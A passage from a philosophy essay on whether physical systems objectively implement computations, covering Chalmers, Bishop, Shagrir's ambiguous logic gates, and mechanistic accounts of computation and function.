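Chalmers admits that a system could still meet the new definition without performing the computation. If every region of a system recorded the complete previous state of every other region, someone could again pair the records with the automaton's states at will. But with three regions, each record would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and the system would be larger than the known universe, so no such system could plausibly exist. The definition is still not quite right, because it would count such a system as computing if one did exist, and Chalmers thinks it would not be. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but does not work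 out what "uniform" would mean.

Chalmers agrees that one object implements many automata and that an observer may choose which of them to mention, but he denies that it implements every automaton. He seems to be right about automata with many interacting parts, provided we know what counts as a separate part.

Sprevak argues that computing does not require separate regions for separate elements. AM radio carries different signals at different frequencies through the same space, and a computer could store its elements in the same way. The mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory, stored them as pulses travelling one after another through the same liquid. Chalmers himself mentions computers that move data around in memory while they work. Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not enough. If we pick out several adjoining regions of a rock, each implements any automaton we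 like by Putnam's method, and we can treat whatever happens at the borders as the inputs and outputs that the regions exchange. The rock as a whole then seems to implement any combinatorial-state automaton.

The objection about necessity is convincing. The other objection is less convincing because the construction, as it stands, matches only one run. Sprevak says it is not hard to make the transitions hold in other cases too, but he does not show how, and Chalmers's calculation suggests that the regions would have to grow at an impossible rate. Sprevak thinks the idea of independent parts is sound but needs a better explanation, which he would base on what the parts represent. Anyone who adopts that explanation must then explain representation without appealing to an observer.

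### Bishop's finite run

The computer scientist Mark Bishop thinks Chalmers's whole approach requires too much. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), he claims only that, over a limited time, a rock goes through the same trace as any given automaton running on a given input, not that it implements every automaton. He claims this is enough to create a problem for anyone who believes in conscious computers.

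His first example is a machine of Turing's, in which a wheel moves through three positions, one each second, unless a brake holds it. The machine's table branches because the next position depends on the brake. But if we stipulate that the brake is off for seven seconds, the wheel can only go through q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3, q1, and Putnam's method can match that sequence to the states of any object. The same argument applies to a robot that is supposed to be conscious because of its program. If we record everything its sensors deliver from when it is switched on until it is switched off, and hold that input fixed, the program also goes through a single series of states, and a rock can go through a matching one.

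Bishop (2009), in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, presents the resulting *reductio ad absurdum*, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies". If running the right program produces conscious experience, experience is present in every open physical system, since every such system goes through the right states. This is *panpsychism*, the view that consciousness is everywhere in matter. Bishop thinks panpsychism is implausible, given what we know about the physical world, and concludes that running a program does not produce experience.

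Chalmers would answer that the rock has only the trace. Bishop replies by imagining two robots looking at a red square. R1 has a full program of the kind that Chalmers requires, and R2 gets the same series of states from Putnam's mapping. If Chalmers is right, only R1 experiences red. Bishop then turns R1 into R2 by deleting, one at a time, the transitions that R1 never makes while it looks at the square. He asks which deletion would make the experience of red fade. It seems absurd that deleting something the robot never used could change its experience.

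### Whether unused machinery can matter to experience

Bishop's premise is attractive, and others have held something like it. Chalmers cites a 1989 argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin that blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system would not plausibly change or remove the system's experience. Chalmers says the argument needs separate treatment and does not answer it there.

The deletions in Bishop's story pose a problem, because each one replaces a branching transition with a straight one. In a working robot, a branching transition is a point where something checks the input: *if the store holds red, do this; otherwise, do that*. When the square is red, the "otherwise" part is idle, but the check still runs. If Bishop removes only the idle parts, the robot still does everything it did before, with thousands of components affecting one another, and is nothing like a rock. Removing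 the checks as well brings it closer to a rock, but also removes something the robot was using. So one can agree that unused machinery makes no difference and still deny that R1 and a rock have the same experience.

Chalmers has objected that R2 acts like a clockwork toy, because it would report a red square whatever was in front of it. Bishop answers that R1 would do the same if a fault left a red square permanently in its image store, and that nobody thinks the fault would affect its experience. But the damaged R1 has lost only its link to the world. If the store had held a blue square, the rest of the robot would have responded differently. Chalmers had already made this point in 1996 about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose visual cortex would still respond if stimulated.

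A functionalist could also reject the premise. Whether someone knows French depends on what she would say if a Frenchman spoke to her, even if none ever does. On a functionalist view, all mental states depend partly on what would happen in other circumstances. That is easy to accept for knowledge but harder for a pain or a glimpse of red, which seem to depend only on what is going on at the time. Bishop therefore has not shown that a rock would be conscious if a computer were, but he has raised a real difficulty for functionalists. They must say either that present experience depends partly on transitions that never happen, or that it depends on actual physical activity and not on the computation as Chalmers defines it.

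Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, restate the reductio with two conditions: that computational structure alone determines consciousness, and that any physical system can, over a finite time, implement any computation under a suitable interpretation. They take the absurd result as a reason to reject the first condition, but someone who accepts Chalmers's definition will reject the second. Percy (2024) finds that computational theories of consciousness come under pressure to weaken at least one of three claims: that computation is causally relevant, that the material does not matter, and that consciousness is not nearly everywhere. Percy thinks some complex algorithms may avoid this pressure, but none that anyone has specified so far.

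### When the mapping does the computing

Suppose someone claims that a rock is testing whether 91 is prime. To say which of the rock's conditions means "no", she has to work out herself that 91 is 7 times 13. The rock supplies only a series of different conditions, as any clock would. This suggests another reply to Putnam, that whoever maps the rock's conditions to the computation is doing the computing. Schweizer makes a similar point about Searle's wall. If observers interpreted the wall's radiation as coded sentences, they would be doing the "real cognitive work" themselves.

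People often put this reply in terms of complexity. For a laptop, one short rule about which voltages count as 1 may cover a great many memory cells at every moment, while the rock needs a list with an entry for each step. But we could replace the list with a short rule too. We could count the minutes that have passed, run the program for that many steps, and pair the rock's condition with the result. Because this rule contains the whole program, the length of the mapping is not quite the right measure. A better measure is how much of the computation someone has to repeat to apply the mapping. The notepad does badly by this measure because, to find out whether "coin, push, coin, coin" stands for Open, one has to go down the list and apply the turnstile's table to each entry.

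An added device can also do most of the computing attributed to an object. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* discusses an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a bucket of water becomes a Coke machine. Each coin dropped into the water leaves it in a new state and makes a distinct pattern of ripples. If a device releases a can of Coke in response to the right ripples, the bucket and the device together work as a Coke machine. But the device must respond correctly to the ripples from every possible series of coins, so it does most of what we would expect the machine itself to do.

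Schiller proposes a test to exclude the bucket. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if exchanging them would leave the system's pattern of behaviour unchanged. In a real Coke machine, the different ways of having five cents inside are interchangeable. In the bucket, an exchange would produce different ripples, and someone would have to readjust the device that responds to them. The test restricts which physical states can be grouped together, and it makes no reference to observers.

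The complexity reply explains why nobody can use a rock to find anything out. But the rock may still be computing, because a mapping that is useless to us still exists. Schweizer mentions Millhouse's proposal to compare mappings by their algorithmic simplicity. He grants that the comparison is objective, but thinks it measures how useful a description is. Simplicity also comes in degrees, so a computational functionalist who relied on this test would have to choose a cut-off or accept that having a mind is a matter of degree too.

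### Letting the bucket compute

Schweizer accepts the simple mapping account without restrictions and considers it harmless. Suppose scientists discover that the brain works by manipulating sentences in an inner code, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed. Under the simple mapping account, a bucket of water also implements that system. But the absurd conclusion that the bucket has a mind follows only if anything that implements the system has a mind. Schweizer rejects this further claim, which Chalmers calls the *computational sufficiency thesis*. He points out that scientists in other fields manage without anything like it. Nobody has a neat sufficient condition for being a brain or a tectonic plate, and he thinks that having a mind is a matter of degree, on a continuum from very simple organisms to people.

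For Schweizer, the brain is interesting because people can talk, plan and play games, and a bucket can't. A psychologist who wants to explain these abilities will consider only mappings that begin with real inputs, end with real outputs and follow the brain's causal pathways between them. Such a mapping can be tested, because it predicts both what the person will say and which brain state will come next. Schweizer treats these restrictions as part of the psychologist's project, not part of what "implements" means. He holds that computation in general is a description we project onto the world according to our interests.

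This is a good defence of computational psychology, but it gives up computational functionalism, because computational functionalists hold the sufficiency thesis. Less also depends on our interests than Schweizer suggests. Our interests explain why a psychologist cares about mappings that follow the pathways from ear to mouth, but whether a mapping follows those pathways depends on the brain, and the bucket has no such pathways.

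## Whether one device can perform several computations at once

Chalmers concedes that one object can implement several automata, and his requirements allow this. Philosophers call it *computational indeterminacy* when a device implements several different computations at once and nothing inside it determines which one it performs. The claim that this happens is far weaker than Putnam's, because it concerns only some devices, each with a few computations. But the replies to Putnam do not answer it, because in the cases that follow, unlike the case of the rock, the grouping stays the same from one moment to the next, each part of the computation has its own part of the device, and the device would follow the computation's table whatever inputs it received.

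### One gate with two sets of labels

A *logic gate* is a circuit that combines two-valued signals. An AND gate outputs "true" only if both inputs are true, and an OR gate outputs "true" if at least one is. The signals are voltages, so somebody has to decide which voltage to call true. Spencer, Roesch and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Platforms of Computation*, hold that a physical system computes only once an observer has mapped its states to meanings, for instance by reading 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0. Bishop and Nasuto, two of those colleagues, later illustrated the point with a gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. Dewhurst discusses the same gate in *Rejecting the Received View* and credits it to Sprevak.

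| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means true | If 0 V means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The same gate computes AND if 5 volts means true and OR if 0 volts means true. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that, at the most basic level, what a system computes always depends on an observer's mapping.

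The example supports less than that, because only the labels differ between the last two columns. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, call this *interpretative indeterminacy* and note that the two readings have the same functional structure. They also give the example of an adder that takes 2 and 3 and gives 5. If we let each number *n* stand for 2ⁿ, the same run takes 4 and 8 and gives 32, so under this reading the device multiplies. Slide rules work this way. The user adds two lengths but reads off a product, because the marks are logarithmically spaced.

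Labels are not a problem for computational functionalism, because renaming a system's states doesn't change their causes and effects. Relabeling also can't make the gate compute every function. Swapping true and false turns AND into OR, but no choice of labels turns AND into XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

### One gate with two groupings

The philosopher Oron Shagrir gives a harder case in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. His gate P distinguishes three ranges of voltage: low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and every other pair gives a middle output. To describe P as a two-valued gate, we have to group the middle range with either the low or the high range. In the table, 1 always stands for the group with the higher voltages.

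| Inputs, in either order | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

P is an AND gate if we group the middle voltage with low, and an OR gate if we group it with high. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this *functional indeterminacy*. The labels stay fixed while the grouping of voltages into states changes.

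P's behaviour limits how we can group its states. We cannot group high with low and leave middle on its own, because two low inputs give a low output, while a low and a high input give a middle output. Inputs of the same kind would then lead to outputs of different kinds. So whether a grouping fits P is a fact about P, and two groupings fit.

Shagrir's gate Q shows that two computations by one device can differ in more than their labels. Q outputs high when exactly one input is high, low when both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. It computes XOR if middle is grouped with low and OR if middle is grouped with high. Swapping true and false turns AND into OR, but no relabelling turns XOR into OR. Suppose P and Q receive the same two inputs. If middle counts as 0, the pair adds two binary digits. Two high inputs produce high from P and middle from Q, which reads as 10, the binary for two.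 If middle counts as 1, both gates compute OR, and the same output reads as 11.

Shagrir claims that this method works at any scale, so that for any computation, someone could build a device that implements both it and another computation with as many gates and as much memory. He does not think ordinary devices are like this, and he allows that such gates might be costly and inefficient. Three-range gates also restrict which computations can go together. For example, no gate can compute XOR when the middle range counts as 0 and AND when it counts as 1. Given one high and one low input, XOR requires a high output, but AND requires a low one. Four ranges would lift this restriction, because they could represent every pair of digits, with one digit for each computation.

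### Two minds in one machine

Such devices create a problem for the computational sufficiency thesis. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir supposes that the thesis is true, so that implementing some very complex automaton is enough for a mind. An engineer could build that automaton from gates like P and Q, chosen so that the machine also implements a second automaton of the same complexity. If the second automaton is also enough for a mind, the machine has two minds, which depend on the same voltages in the same wires at the same time.

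Both minds could run the same program. Shagrir describes another gate that computes AND on either grouping. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. When both inputs are middle, they count as two 0s on one grouping and two 1s on the other. A machine built entirely from gates that compute the same function on both groupings would implement one automaton twice, in different states. One mind might experience a ball as wholly red while the other experienced it as wholly blue. Neither would have contradictory experiences or need to know about the other.

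Shagrir offers no proof that such a machine is possible, partly because nobody knows which automata would be enough for a mind. Chalmers had already considered the possibility and was not troubled by it. He compared it to a powerful future computer running two complex AI programs at once. Two programs normally use different parts of memory, while these two computations use the same voltages, but someone could still interfere with one computation without affecting the other. For example, lowering the voltage in a wire from middle to low changes the digit from 1 to 0 on one grouping and leaves it at 0 on the other.

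Shagrir thinks the extra minds make the sufficiency thesis less plausible, because they would be deluded and would have no effects of their own. If a robot's eyes and arms fitted only one of its two computations, for example, the other mind would be wrong about its surroundings and would not control what the robot did. It is hard to see how any of us could be sure we are not such a mind. This is a serious problem for the thesis, and it casts doubt on the assumption that each brain has only one mind. But it doesn't show that minds depend on observers, because if the thesis is true, the machine has two minds even if nobody ever describes it.

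A defender of the thesis could restore that assumption by stipulating that only the most detailed automaton a system implements can be its mind. For P, that is the automaton that distinguishes all three ranges. Shagrir calls this rule ad hoc. It would mean that a woman would no longer count as having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

### Whether content fixes the computation

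Shagrir's own solution is to distinguish computing from implementing. P implements both AND and OR, whatever anyone thinks about it, but in a given setting it typically *computes* only one of them. He argues for this in four steps:

1. A physical system may implement several automata at once.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of these automata in one setting and a different one in another.
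3. So something must determine which automaton counts.
4. That something is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

Suppose P is part of a sensor whose low and middle outputs mean "apple" and whose high output means "orange". Low and middle then count as one state because they share a content, and P computes AND. If we move the sensor to a place where its middle output means "orange" instead, P computes OR. Changing the contents to "green" and "red" would not change the computation if the outputs were still grouped the same way. Shagrir (2018) accepts, in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, that if a system's internal states have no content, there may be no fact about which computation it performs.

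On this proposal, computation is only as objective as content is. Dewhurst argues that the content of a machine's states always comes from an external observer. He adapts Dennett's example of a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. Whether the machine's internal state means "quarter" or "quarter-balboa" depends on factors like which country it is in and which coins it usually receives. If Dewhurst is right, letting content determine the computation makes computation observer-relative. His example is not decisive, though, because a machine's location and history are facts about its surroundings, not about an observer. Shagrir treats the nature of content as a separate question.

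The same problem comes up in an exchange with the philosopher Frances Egan, who holds that computational structures are real but that content is a gloss, roughly something theorists add for their own explanatory purposes. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, maintains that content determines which mathematical function a system computes. Egan restates his point in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* by saying that, if he is right, the computational description is also partly a gloss.

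Computational functionalists have a further reason to reject the proposal. They want to explain minds, including what mental states are about, in terms of computation, so they cannot appeal to content to say which computation a device is performing. Shagrir points out that they could restate their thesis in terms of implementation, which does not involve content. But P implements both automata, so the restated thesis would again imply extra minds.

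### Whether the surroundings settle it

Perhaps causal relations can determine what a device computes, without any appeal to content. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a device's interaction with its immediate surroundings can do this. Suppose P's output drives a robot's arm. If the arm moves at both middle and high voltage, the two voltages count as one state for the robot, and P works as an OR gate. If the arm moves only at high voltage, P works as an AND gate. No one has to interpret the output to tell which gate P is, because an engineer can set the output to each voltage in turn and watch the arm.

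Spencer and colleagues come close to this view when they allow that the observer that maps a system's states could be another machine or another layer of the same computer. If an "observer" can be any circuit that responds to a voltage, computation no longer depends on observers in Searle's sense.

Shagrir replies that the arm might also have three responses, namely no movement, a small movement and a large one. We could then group the small movement with either of the others, so the same ambiguity would arise outside the device. This is possible, but only if everything P affects responds differently to each of the three ranges. If any of those things responds in the same way to two ranges, that favours grouping those two together.

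He also objects that if a system's surroundings help determine whether it has a mind, then implementing an automaton is not enough for having one. That is correct, so a strict defender of the sufficiency thesis cannot appeal to surroundings for a system as a whole. She can still do so for most of the system's parts, because a gate inside a computer is surrounded mostly by other gates.

### Whether the device performs both computations

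We could also accept, as Chalmers does, that P performs both computations, or say that it really computes the full three-range table, from which AND and OR both follow. Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo defend versions of the second view. Shagrir objects that this view threatens the idea that two devices can perform the same computation. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all do the same job in the same way, and someone discovers that a component in one of them has an extra stable voltage. If only the most detailed table counts, that sensor computes something different from the rest. Real components may always differ in some such detail, so perhaps no two devices would perform the same computation.

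This is a good objection to treating the most detailed table as the *only* computation, but not to the claim that P performs both. Two sensors can share one computation without sharing all of them, just as two people can share a language even if one of them also speaks another.

### Whole computers and whole brains

A single gate may be a misleading example. Larger systems allow fewer readings, because the same grouping has to work throughout the system. Shagrir notes that we can read a row of four P gates as four ANDs or four ORs, but not as AND, OR, AND, OR. Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that larger systems allow fewer readings, but add that the remaining readings still depend on a choice of threshold.

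Some double readings remain however large the system is. We can still swap true and false throughout a circuit of any size. A device built from special gates also keeps both its groupings as it grows. If we alternate P with the gate that is AND on either grouping, we get a row that reads as four ANDs on one grouping and as AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. Shagrir reports a proof by Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf that, with five or more gates of this double kind, the two readings are almost never logically equivalent.

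An ordinary digital computer's surroundings and size together nearly determine which computation it performs. Its designers chose gates that respond in the same way to all voltages below a certain level and push their outputs towards two extremes, so at each step the next circuit determines which voltages are grouped together. A second grouping is extremely unlikely to fit billions of such gates by chance. Swapping true and false is still possible, but it changes only the labels.

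Brains are harder to interpret than designed devices because nobody chose their thresholds. A neuron either fires or does not, but when and how often it fires can also affect the cells it connects to. Neuroscientists must therefore test which differences matter to the next cell, and in some places they may find that two ways of grouping a neuron's activity fit equally well. Psychologists and computational functionalists can then say that this part of the brain performs both computations. Functionalists would have to accept a second mind only if the second computation extended through enough of the brain and was of the kind they think sufficient for a mind. Nobody has given a reason to think that any actual brain meets these conditions.

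## Whether mechanisms are found or drawn by the describer

A *mechanism* is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. A neuroscientist is looking for one when testing which differences in a neuron's firing affect the next cell. Some philosophers think mechanisms can determine what a system computes, independently of any observer. This works only if the mechanisms themselves do not depend on who describes them.

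### How a mechanistic explanation works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists what goes into a mechanistic explanation. Someone who wanted to explain how the heart pumps would go through these steps:

1. *Fix the phenomenon.* The heart takes in blood at low pressure and pushes it out at higher pressure, in one direction.
2. *Find the parts.* The heart has four chambers with muscular walls, and valves at their exits.
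3. *Find out what the parts do.* The muscle contracts and relaxes, and the valves open and close as the pressure on either side changes.
4. *Work out how the parts and their activities fit together.* The upper chambers contract just before the lower ones, and the valves stop blood from flowing back. The same parts in a heap would pump nothing.
5. *Check by intervention.* The investigator changes one thing from outside and sees what else changes.

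In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part of a system belongs to its mechanism. It is enough that changing the part changes what the whole system does, and that changing what the system does changes the part. A heart valve meets both conditions, though its colour meets neither. If a surgeon holds the valve open, the heart moves less blood forward, and if the patient runs upstairs, the valve opens and closes faster.

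Critics objected that the valve's movements are part of the pumping, so they cannot also be an effect of it. Craver and two colleagues have since treated the test only as evidence. In their view, the valve is a component because it lies on the causal route from the blood's arrival to its departure. A describer has to say where the route starts and ends, but what lies on it does not depend on the describer.

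Mechanists also distinguish an explanation of how some parts *could* produce a phenomenon from an explanation of how they *do*. The main way to tell these apart is to intervene on the parts.

### Piccinini's computing mechanisms

Piccinini uses this kind of explanation to define physical computation. In his account, a system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of manipulating *vehicles* according to a rule. A vehicle is anything that can take different values, such as a voltage or a row of marbles. The rule must concern only the differences between vehicles, whatever they are made of. A carburettor does not compute, because the rule for what it does is about fuel and air.

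Dewhurst defends an early version of the account, from 2007, in which the vehicles are strings of *digits* and the parts that manipulate them are *processors*. Two states count as the same digit if every processor of a given type treats them the same way. In a laptop, 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts are the same digit because each circuit that receives them responds to both the same way. Putnam's rock has no such digits, because no part of it responds the same way to all the conditions he groups as A.

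Digits do not need to have meanings. In Piccinini's example, a program makes a machine repeat an action until a variable P has the value TRUE. A programmer may read "TRUE" as the English word, but in the machine it only picks out the state P must be in for the action to stop. In Dewhurst's terms, a voltage *instantiates* a digit rather than representing it.

Piccinini's account also requires the mechanism to have a function, partly to allow for mistakes. Suppose a pocket calculator with a damaged circuit shows 5 for 2 + 2. If computing were only following some rule, the damaged calculator would be correctly following a different rule. But if its function is to add, it has made an error. So on this account, whether a machine can really compute wrongly depends on whether there is a fact about what its function is.

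### A gate that is neither AND nor OR

Dewhurst argues that an objective account of computation has to leave out representation. He thinks his vending machine example shows that content comes from an outside observer. If computing required content, it would depend on the observer too, so he rejects the common view that there is no computation without representation.

The gate that can be labelled in two ways therefore computes neither AND nor OR until someone assigns the labels. Objectively, it turns certain pairs of input voltages into certain output voltages.

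This is quite a small loss. Take a gate X whose output is high only if both inputs are high, and a gate Y whose output is low only if both inputs are low. If "high" means true, X is an AND gate and Y is an OR gate, and if "low" means true, it is the other way round. Considered separately and without labels, the two gates even have the same structure, because each produces one of its outputs only when both inputs match that output. But if an engineer wires them into one circuit and sends both a high and a low input, X puts out low and Y puts out high, and the circuits further along respond differently. So the circuit does contain two different kinds of gate, although there is no fact about which kind is AND. That seems the right result, since engineers can use either convention. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) notes that some early electronic computers used the opposite convention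 from today's.

Dewhurst individuates devices by the physical organisation of their digits and processors, not by their voltages. If voltages had to match, a computer made of marbles could never perform the same computation as an electronic one. He accepts that, on his account, two machines might perform different computations even if their inputs and outputs mean the same, because they may work differently inside.

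A chess computer and a machine that predicts the stock market would perform the same computation if they processed their digits in the same way. Bishop and Nasuto describe a similar case in which a chess program controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it. They are right that nothing inside the machine makes it a chess player rather than a light controller. But the machine transforms the same digits in the same way in both settings, which is what Dewhurst calls computation.

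Dewhurst's view limits what a computational theory can explain in psychology. People say that the visual system computes depth, but on his view the word "depth" belongs to a separate theory of what brain states represent. A cognitive scientist would need both theories to explain how anyone catches a ball.

### Whether functions are in the heart or in the question

In Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, a part's *role function* is a capacity that helps explain some capacity of a larger system. Craver takes the idea from the philosopher Robert Cummins. As The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out, this definition makes producing pressure waves as much a function of the heart as contracting, because the heart does both within a larger system. Which one a researcher calls the heart's function depends on what she is trying to explain.

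Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, calls functional description "ineliminably perspectival" because it rests in the end on an observer's decisions about what matters in the system. The same argument can be made about the boundaries of a mechanism. The lungs are part of the mechanism by which the body supplies its muscles with oxygen, but not part of the mechanism by which the heart pumps. Someone therefore has to specify which phenomenon is being explained before anyone can say whether the mechanism includes the lungs.

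The usual reply is that some functions are facts about nature. One version is the appeal to natural selection discussed in connection with Searle. In *Teleological Functions* (The Brains Blog, 2021), Piccinini reports that he has long been dissatisfied with the two main accounts of function. He has worked with Justin Garson and Corey Maley on an alternative that explains functions as contributions to goals. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, describe these goals as objective, such as an organism's survival. A heart's pumping, unlike its thumping, helps keep an animal alive regardless of anyone's interests.

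Both versions have difficulties. If functions come from history, two hearts that are exactly alike could have different functions because their pasts differ. That is awkward for mechanists, who want to explain what a thing does by its present parts and organisation. Dewhurst and Isaac object that appealing to goals only moves the problem, since we can ask what makes survival a *goal* and not merely something living things tend to do.

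Their objection is fair, but it does not affect the causal facts about pumping and survival. The remaining dispute is whether those facts also set a standard that a heart can fail to meet. Doctors call a heart attack a malfunction. A perspectivalist can agree with them about every cause and effect involved, and add that we call it a malfunction because we care about staying alive. Explaining malfunction by our interests is hardly controversial for the broken calculator, because only its makers and users ever wanted it to add, but it is controversial for a brain that miscomputes.

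Something may not need a function to count as a mechanism. The minimal definition that many philosophers now use leaves functions out, so it allows for mechanisms that serve no purpose, such as the definite series of steps by which a blood clot destroys heart muscle.

Dewhurst and Isaac think Craver cannot limit the observer's role to functions. Craver holds that once someone has specified a mechanism, there is a fact about its levels, with muscle cells below the heart and the heart below the circulatory system. Dewhurst and Isaac reply that researchers sort parts into levels by their functions, so if functions are perspectival, levels are too. Their example is ephaptic coupling, in which neurons affect one another through the electric fields around them rather than across synapses. Its mechanism cuts across the levels of the familiar mechanism for synaptic firing.

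They are probably right that the brain has no single set of levels that suits every question. But the two mechanisms explain different effects. A researcher who studies synapses could check a colleague's account of ephaptic coupling by manipulating the electric fields, without sharing the colleague's interests. The levels depend on the phenomenon being explained, and the observer only chooses which phenomenon to ask about.

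### The heart as pump, gland and oscillator

The heart is a pump, a gland and an oscillator. It is a gland because muscle cells in its upper chambers, when stretched by incoming blood, release a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water. It is an oscillator because a small patch of cells in the right upper chamber sets off a regular beat without any signal from the brain. Each description refers to a different phenomenon, which has its own mechanism.

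| The heart as | Phenomenon | Main working parts | An intervention that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Blood moves in one direction | Chambers, valves, muscle | Hold a valve open |
| Gland | The kidneys excrete more salt and water | Hormone-releasing cells in the upper chambers | Block the hormone's release |
| Oscillator | The beat keeps a regular rhythm | Pacemaker cells and the channels in their membranes | Cool the pacemaker cells |

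A heart surgeon, a kidney specialist and a pacemaker designer will choose different rows, and none of them has to deny what the others say. The rows are not independent, since the stretching that releases the hormone depends on how much blood flows through the heart.

Some descriptions, unlike these, are simply wrong. Dewhurst and Isaac recall that the ancient physician Galen thought the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood, which led him to interpret its central wall as a filter. William Harvey later compared the heart to a pump, which led to a correct account of what its muscles do. Galen's interest in how the body gets rid of waste was reasonable and directed his attention to the wall, but it could not make the wall porous. If someone closes the other exits of a healthy adult heart and forces water into one side, none of it comes through to the other.

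The heart can have many correct descriptions without describers making them up. A list that pairs each heartbeat with a step in a run of WordStar also fails because, like Putnam's grouping of the rock's states, it matches only a single run.

### Levin on "machine" as a way of looking

In the Noema essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin takes the perspectival view much further than Craver does. Biologists have long argued about whether organisms are machines, and Levin thinks both sides wrongly assume that there is one correct answer. In his view, an orthopaedic surgeon should treat a body as a mechanical machine and a psychotherapist should not. He proposes that people who call a system a "machine", an "agent" or a "mind" are suggesting a way of dealing with it, such as rewiring it, resetting its goals, training it or talking to it, rather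 than stating what it is.

Levin also says that this does not mean "anything goes", because researchers have to test how well each set of tools lets them predict and control the system. He has a stake in this because his laboratory studies cells and tissues as things with goals and memories, and he expects biologists to judge that approach by its results.

This empirical test makes Levin's view less radical than slogans such as "nothing is anything" suggest. Training works on a dog but not on a mechanical clock because the two differ, and whether a system changes its behaviour when rewarded does not depend on who is asking. Levin himself states as a finding that small networks of interacting chemicals can learn. The word "machine" does seem to depend on the speaker, because it can imply that something is predictable, or built, or fully understood by those who know its parts, and speakers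 differ in which of these they mean.

Even if he is right about machines, his conclusion does not apply to mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a scientist who says that cells contain a mechanism for making proteins means that certain parts of the cell interact to produce proteins, not that cells are like machines.

### Whether a well-drawn map still needs a mapmaker

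In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver proposed a standard for computational models of the brain, which they call *model-to-mechanism mapping*. Under this standard, a model explains how a system produces a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or other features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components. The model need not include every detail of the mechanism, but it must include some. A model that only matches the system's inputs and outputs describes the phenomenon without explaining it.

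Sorting algorithms show what the requirement adds. Curtis-Trudel compares *selection sort*, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, with the faster *mergesort*. Two laptops, each running one of these algorithms, will produce identical sorted lists. But if an engineer doubles the length of a long list, the laptop running selection sort will take about four times as long, and the other only slightly more than twice as long. A model of mergesort would fit the outputs of both machines but the inner workings of only one, and which one it fits doesn't depend on how anyone labels the voltages.

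Bishop and Nasuto grant that the requirement is a real advance in method, but deny that it removes the observer. It ensures, they write, that "the map is well drawn", but does not turn the map into the territory. A good fit shows that a computational description is apt, and they take aptness to be a relation between a description and a mechanism, not a property of the mechanism alone. They reply in the same way to Marcin Miłkowski, who grounds the brain's computational functions in evolution. Natural selection favours mechanisms that do useful things, but it does not determine how to group their states, and different groupings yield incompatible computational descriptions.

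They support this with a gate that computes AND or OR depending on how it is labeled. The example is too weak because the grouping is the same under either labeling. Shagrir's gates would have supported the claim better, though whether a grouping fits one of his gates is still a fact about the gate.

They also argue from multiple realisability. If a brain and a chip perform the same computation, what they share must be an abstract type, and it takes a mapmaker to identify which systems belong to the type. Identification does take a mapmaker, but a system can belong to a type without being identified. Human and octopus hearts, for example, are very different organs, and both were pumps long before anyone classed them together.

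Their criticism is stronger when it is about consciousness. Even if a system matches a model of the brain in every respect that Kaplan and Craver require, it does not follow that the system experiences anything or that anything matters to it. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that mechanists do not generally claim that it follows. Kaplan and Craver meant their requirement for explanations of what brains do, and a theory of consciousness that relied on it would need a further argument.

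Curtis-Trudel accepts that the mapping between physical states and a computation depends on a describer, but tries to show that this matters little. He modifies the simple mapping account so that a system implements a computation only relative to a *labelling scheme*, which groups the system's physical states and assigns a mathematical value to each group. He compares this with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which the same pile on a table is fifty-two cards or one pack, depending on what is counted. This does not make counting trivial, because once it is clear what to count, only one answer is right.

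He argues that researchers often have good reasons to choose one scheme over another. Engineers build circuits with two stable voltages, so it makes sense to group states around those voltages. Neuroscientists choose groupings that fit what they already know about the brain's structure and the behaviour they want to explain. Once researchers have fixed the scheme, experiments can show that a system performs one computation rather than another, or that it performs none.

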